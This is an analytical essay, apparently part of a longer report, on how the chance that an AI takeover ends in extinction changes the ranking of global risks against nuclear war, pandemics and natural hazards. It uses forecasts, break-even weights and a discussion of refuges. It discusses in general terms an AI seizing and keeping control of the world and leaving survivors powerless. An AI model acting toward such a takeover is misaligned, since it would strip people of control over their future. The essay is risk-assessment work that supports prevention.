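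Suppose two people both have a p(doom) of 10%, meaning that they see a 10% chance of an AI takeover that is a permanent disaster for humanity. The first thinks nine-tenths of those disasters would kill everyone, and the second thinks nine-tenths would leave people alive but powerless. They therefore put the chance of extinction at 9% and 1%, but a survey that merged the outcomes would show them in complete agreement. If the argument about survivors persuaded the second person to raise their estimate of extinction from 1% to 9%, their p(doom) would still be 10%.

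A forecast of extinction alone isn't enough to test the argument either, because a 1% forecast could mean a 2% chance of a takeover with a 50% chance of killing everyone, or a 50% chance of a takeover with a 2% chance of killing everyone. A survey would have to ask each respondent how likely a takeover is, how many people would survive the first years, and whether any of the survivors' descendants would be alive centuries later.

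## How the argument changes the ranking of global risks

Governments and charities that want to prevent global catastrophes have to decide which to work on first. The tournament's superforecasters thought nuclear weapons more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe, but AI more likely to cause extinction. Which of the two risks should take priority therefore depends on how much worse extinction is than a catastrophe that people survive.

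### What a ranking counts

Natural hazards are a simple example, because scientists can estimate how often they occur. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), a RAND study for the US government, puts the average interval between volcanic supereruptions at about 15,000 years, and between impacts of asteroids about 3 kilometres wide at about 10 million years. The chance in any one century is therefore about 1 in 150 for a supereruption and 1 in 100,000 for an asteroid impact of that size.

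The eruption is far more likely to happen than the asteroid impact, but it might not rank far ahead by the chance of causing extinction, because an asteroid of that size could do more damage. The asteroid would rank first if an impact, once it happened, were more than about 670 times as likely as the eruption to kill everyone.

A ranking could also count expected deaths, or the loss of humanity's future, which can happen even if people survive. The argument about survivors changes some of these measures much more than others. Suppose someone expects an AI takeover to kill 99% of humanity, and the argument then persuades them that the other 1% would die too. Their estimate of the chance of a catastrophe stays the same, and their estimate of deaths among people alive today rises by about 1% at most. But their estimate of the chance of extinction rises from almost zero to the full chance of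 a takeover.

### Ord's ranking

In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) ranks risks by how likely they are to cause the loss of humanity's future. This loss could be extinction, a collapse of civilisation from which people never recover, or a dystopia they can never escape. He puts the risk over the next hundred years at 1 in 10 for misaligned AI, 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, and 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change.

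Ord thought AI was 100 times as dangerous as nuclear war. The superforecasters thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction, but only about half as likely to cause a global catastrophe. Part of the difference is that Ord's definition of existential catastrophe is broader and includes takeovers that leave people alive but powerless. He probably also thinks a takeover is more likely than they do, since his 10% estimate for AI is nearly five times their estimate for AI catastrophes of every kind.

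In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord judged that the risk from climate change had fallen, because the worst emissions scenarios had become unlikely and scientists had narrowed their estimates of how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide. He thought nuclear risk had risen, because Russia had invaded Ukraine, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals was due to expire in 2026, and a foundation that had provided about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear risk had withdrawn.

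For pandemics and AI, he saw changes for better and for worse. Companies were racing to build more powerful AI, which he considered bad, but governments had begun to take the danger seriously. He gave no new probabilities because, he said, he had usually rounded the old ones to the nearest factor of ten, and none had changed that much.

Rounding is unlikely to affect whether AI ranks above nuclear war. If the AI figure were three times lower than 1 in 10 and the nuclear figure three times higher than 1 in 1,000, AI would still be about ten times as dangerous. The order of AI and engineered pandemics is much less certain, since the two estimates differ only by a factor of three.

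### RAND's assessment for the US government

In 2022, the US Congress passed a law requiring an assessment of global catastrophic risks over the next 30 years. Willis and colleagues examined six hazards for the assessment: AI, asteroids and comets, nuclear war, severe climate change, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes.

The law defines existential risk as the potential for human extinction. It defines global catastrophic risk more broadly, to include events that seriously set back civilisation worldwide. The researchers paid particular attention to the collapse of civilisation, meaning a fairly rapid breakdown of social and political order, usually with many deaths. They note that a collapse could lead to extinction later, because the survivors might be unable to deflect an asteroid, or might still have nuclear materials or dangerous pathogens.

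They did not rank the six hazards by probability because they thought the evidence for several was too sparse to support reliable numbers. They also thought the hazards arise in such different ways that comparing them by probability would hide more than it revealed. Instead, they compared the hazards by how far the damage would reach and how good the evidence is. They found little empirical evidence about either the likelihood or the consequences of AI risk.

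They also rated how well scientists understand each step from a disaster to its final outcome. They had medium confidence in what is known about recovery from a catastrophe, but low confidence in what is known about how one leads to collapse or extinction. They stress that low confidence does not mean low probability. The argument about survivors concerns one of the steps they considered poorly understood.

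The 2024 assessment treats AI mainly as something that worsens other dangers, such as war and engineered disease. It found no compelling evidence that an AI takeover could happen within 30 years, and found it unclear how losing control of a very capable AI would lead to a catastrophe. Two of its researchers, Lathrop and Moon, later worked on RAND's 2025 study, which looked for specific ways an AI could kill everyone and could not rule them all out. The 2024 assessment did not examine those methods in the same detail, so it is weak evidence that AI belongs low on a ranking by extinction risk.

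The assessment is more useful on nuclear war. It concludes that current or foreseeable arsenals are unlikely to cause extinction, but that much larger ones might. By one rough calculation, 60,000 weapons that each released a megaton of energy from fission could spread lethal fallout over all the land on Earth, and only people in good shelters would be likely to survive. The Cold War factories could have built that many weapons. The assessment also lists other people's nuclear forecasts, but it gives Ord's as 0.01% when his actual figure is 0.1%.

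### Lists that set AI beside other risks

In May 2023, hundreds of AI experts and public figures signed a one-sentence statement published by the Center for AI Safety. It called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war", as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) recounts. The statement does not rank these risks, so someone could sign it while believing that nuclear war is more likely to kill a billion people, or that extinction from AI is very unlikely but still worth preventing.

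More recent lists do not settle the ranking either. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2026) lists AI alongside climate change, ecological collapse, weapons of mass destruction and asteroids. The foundation is private, so its list is not an official assessment.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to compare 24 risks from AI with one another. They gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. These estimates are much higher than the superforecasters' 2.13% for AI by 2100, but neither can be used to check the other because the survey used a much lower threshold for catastrophe. An outcome could count as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, which is less than an eight-hundredth of the deaths the tournament required, or caused more than $100 billion of damage.

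### A break-even calculation

To combine catastrophe and extinction in one ranking, one has to decide how much extra weight extinction deserves. A simple score is:

**score = chance of catastrophe + W × chance of extinction**

W is the extra weight given to extinction. Extinction also counts as a catastrophe, so its total weight is 1 + W. If W is 0, extinction counts no more than any other global catastrophe. If W is 9, it counts ten times as much.

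Using the superforecasters' medians for 2100, in percentage points, AI scores 2.13 + 0.38W and nuclear weapons score 4 + 0.074W. The two scores are equal when:

**W = (4 − 2.13) ÷ (0.38 − 0.074) ≈ 6.1**

If extinction deserves a larger extra weight than that, AI ranks above nuclear war. The table shows how the scores of five risks change with W.

| Risk | W = 0 | W = 10 | W = 100 | W = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
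| AI | 2.1 | 5.9 | 40 | 382 |
| Nuclear weapons | 4.0 | 4.7 | 11 | 78 |
| Natural pathogens | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 11 |
| Asteroids, volcanoes and other natural events | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.5 | 4.4 |

Engineered pathogens overtake natural ones at an extinction weight of about 24, and asteroids and volcanoes overtake natural pathogens at about 380. Above that, the order never changes, so two people who give extinction weights of 400 and 400 million would rank these risks the same way but disagree about how much to spend on them.

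AI's rank depends on the probability that an AI catastrophe would end in extinction, which the argument about survivors is meant to raise. This table varies only that probability and keeps the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2.13%.

| Chance that an AI catastrophe ends in extinction | Chance of extinction from AI | Weight at which AI overtakes nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| 36% (double) | 0.76% | 2.7 |
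| 18% (superforecasters' medians) | 0.38% | 6.1 |
| 9% (half) | 0.19% | 16 |
| 5% | 0.11% | 58 |
| 3.5% or less | 0.074% or less | never |

The 5% row is close to the ratio found among the superforecasters who were best at predicting other people's forecasts. At that ratio, someone would have to consider extinction nearly 60 times as bad as a typical global catastrophe to rank AI as the top risk. Below about 3.5%, AI would be no more likely than nuclear war to cause extinction, so it would not rank first however bad someone considered extinction to be.

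AI ranks first on the experts' forecasts, whatever the weight. But the AI and nuclear figures came from different experts, so AI may rank first only because the AI experts were more pessimistic.

### How much worse extinction is

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see the greatest difference between peace and the first war, but he thought the difference between the two wars was much greater. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old and could last far longer, so the surviving 1% could have an enormous number of descendants.

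The argument about survivors concerns whether a catastrophe that left some people alive would still end in extinction. Parfit thought a war that killed everyone would be far worse than one that killed 99% of people, so anyone who agrees with him will care a great deal about whether the argument is right.

His view can justify giving extinction a very large weight. Willis and colleagues cite an estimate that perhaps 80 trillion people could live in the future, 10,000 times as many as are alive today. If each of those lives counts as much as a present one, extinction is about 50,000 times as bad as a catastrophe that kills a fifth of humanity. But a weight of 50,000 produces the same ranking as a weight of 400, so supporters of this view can rank these risks without knowing how many people might live in the future.

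Other views count only people who will exist whatever we do. On these views, failing to bring future generations into existence harms nobody, and extinction is bad because of what it does to people already alive. If one counts only their deaths, the weight depends on how many people an ordinary catastrophe kills:

**1 + W = 1 ÷ share of people killed in a catastrophe that humanity survives**

If such a catastrophe kills 10% of people, extinction is ten times as bad, W is 9, and AI ranks first on the superforecasters' medians. If it kills half of humanity, extinction is only twice as bad, W is 1, and nuclear war ranks first. The ranking switches when the catastrophe kills about 14% of people. Someone who gives future generations no weight could therefore still rank AI first, but only if most global catastrophes are close to the minimum size. The estimates of more than five billion famine deaths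 after a US–Russian war suggest that some would be much larger.

The formula also assumes that extinction happens quickly. If survivors lived fairly normal lives while their numbers dwindled over a century, most people alive at the start would lose few years of life to the extinction. The slow decline would then be hardly worse than a recovery on a view that counts only those people, but almost as bad as immediate extinction on Parfit's view.

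A common objection to giving the future so much weight is that it could justify almost any sacrifice now. The political scientist Joseph Nye, whom Willis and colleagues quote, called this a "dictatorship of future generations over the present one". Ethical theories based on justice or social contracts may instead favour preventing likely harms to people alive today, especially the most vulnerable. The usual reply is that such theories give too little weight to people who happen to live later. These theories also tend not to use expected values, so it is harder to tell how they would rank these risks.

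### Small and uncertain probabilities

If the weight is very large, a tiny probability can determine a hazard's rank. With W at 50,000, a hazard with a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction would score 5 points for that alone, more than nuclear war scores for its 4% chance of catastrophe. Anyone could then raise an improbable hazard's rank by persuading people that its probability was not quite zero.

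That is a good reason to distrust the method for one-in-a-million risks, but the forecasts for AI are much higher. The superforecasters' median for extinction from AI is about 1 in 260, and most people would take that chance of dying on a flight seriously. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that people tend to dismiss unlikely events as unrealistic, although an unlikely event can be as worrying as a more likely one if it is very severe.

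Unreliable estimates are a bigger problem. The more weight extinction is given, the more the ranking depends on its probability, which is the least certain number in the calculation. Giving less weight to poorly supported estimates would lower AI's position, but a hazard could then rank low merely because nobody had studied it. For hazards this uncertain, Willis and colleagues recommend more research, and plans that would work reasonably well in many scenarios.

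### Losing the future without extinction

Even a reliable ranking by extinction risk would leave out some of the worst outcomes. In *Concepts of Existential Catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves examines several ways to define an existential catastrophe, including as a loss of humanity's potential or as a sharp fall in the expected value of its future. Both definitions can include events that people survive, such as permanent rule by an AI.

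Greaves also asks whether to judge an event by how things eventually turn out or by what one could expect at the time. The choice matters for nuclear war because survivors might take centuries to rebuild, and until then nobody would know whether the loss was permanent. If they succeeded, the war would not be an existential catastrophe judged by its eventual outcome, but judged by expectations it could be one as soon as it happened, if it made a good future much less likely.

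*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise concludes that deaths alone cannot measure how severe such a catastrophe is. It adds that people could gradually and permanently lose their influence without a catastrophe happening first. The break-even score would not count this loss, because neither many deaths nor extinction would have occurred. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) also counts a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove as an existential risk.

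Counting these outcomes would probably raise AI's position. Suppose, using invented figures, that half of the AI catastrophes that people survive leave them permanently powerless, and that 5% of the nuclear ones leave survivors who never rebuild. The superforecasters' medians would then imply about a 1.3% chance of losing humanity's future from AI and 0.3% from nuclear war. AI would overtake nuclear war at a weight of 1.9 instead of 6.1, even though survivors would be no more likely to die out.

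This is also why Greenblatt doubts that many people should act differently if the chance of extinction after a takeover is 90% rather than 10%. If e is the chance that a takeover ends in extinction, and s is the share of the future's value that humanity loses even if people survive, then:

**expected loss from a takeover = e + (1 − e) × s**

| Share of value lost if people survive | Expected loss if e is 10% | Expected loss if e is 90% |
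|---|---|---|
| 90% | 91% | 99% |
| 50% | 55% | 95% |
| 20% | 28% | 92% |
| 0% | 10% | 90% |

If survival under AI rule would still lose 90% of the future's value, the argument about survivors hardly changes how important it is to prevent a takeover, and Greenblatt's remark is correct. If people could live well under AI rule and the future lost only 20% of its value, a takeover that usually led to extinction would be more than three times as bad as one that usually didn't.

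### Refuges and food stores

The chance of extinction matters more when deciding how to reduce a risk. Some measures prevent a catastrophe, while others help people survive it. Refuges and food stores can help only if it later becomes safe to come out and grow food again.

Willis and colleagues list stockpiles of food and medical supplies among the ways to recover from a nuclear war. For AI, they consider recovery measures "not applicable", because it is too uncertain how a catastrophe would happen and what it would leave behind. The argument about survivors gives a stronger reason to expect little from recovery measures after an AI takeover. A shelter with ten years of food would be little use if the AI still controlled the world after ten years, or had covered the surrounding farmland with solar panels. Nearly all the useful work, such as making AI systems safe, overseeing them and keeping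 the ability to shut them down, would have to happen before the takeover.

A risk could therefore rank first for extinction and still be a poor reason to build refuges. Suppose refuges would halve the chance that a nuclear catastrophe ends in extinction. Based on the superforecasters' median estimates, this would lower the total risk of extinction by 0.037 percentage points. Refuges would have to prevent about a tenth of the extinction risk from AI to lower the total by the same amount.

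Refuges might reduce the extinction risk from AI if some of that risk came from temporary dangers, such as an AI that people managed to shut down or a disease designed with AI's help. If such cases made up a fifth of AI's extinction risk and refuges halved the danger from them, the benefit would be about the same as for nuclear war. If nearly all the risk came from an AI that stayed in control, refuges would help much less.

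Someone who gave extinction no extra weight would still have good reason to pay for food stores. Suppose there is a 1% chance this century of a war that causes a severe nuclear winter, and that food stores and crops prepared in advance would then save a billion people from starving. On average, these preparations would save ten million lives, even if humanity were certain to survive the war without them.
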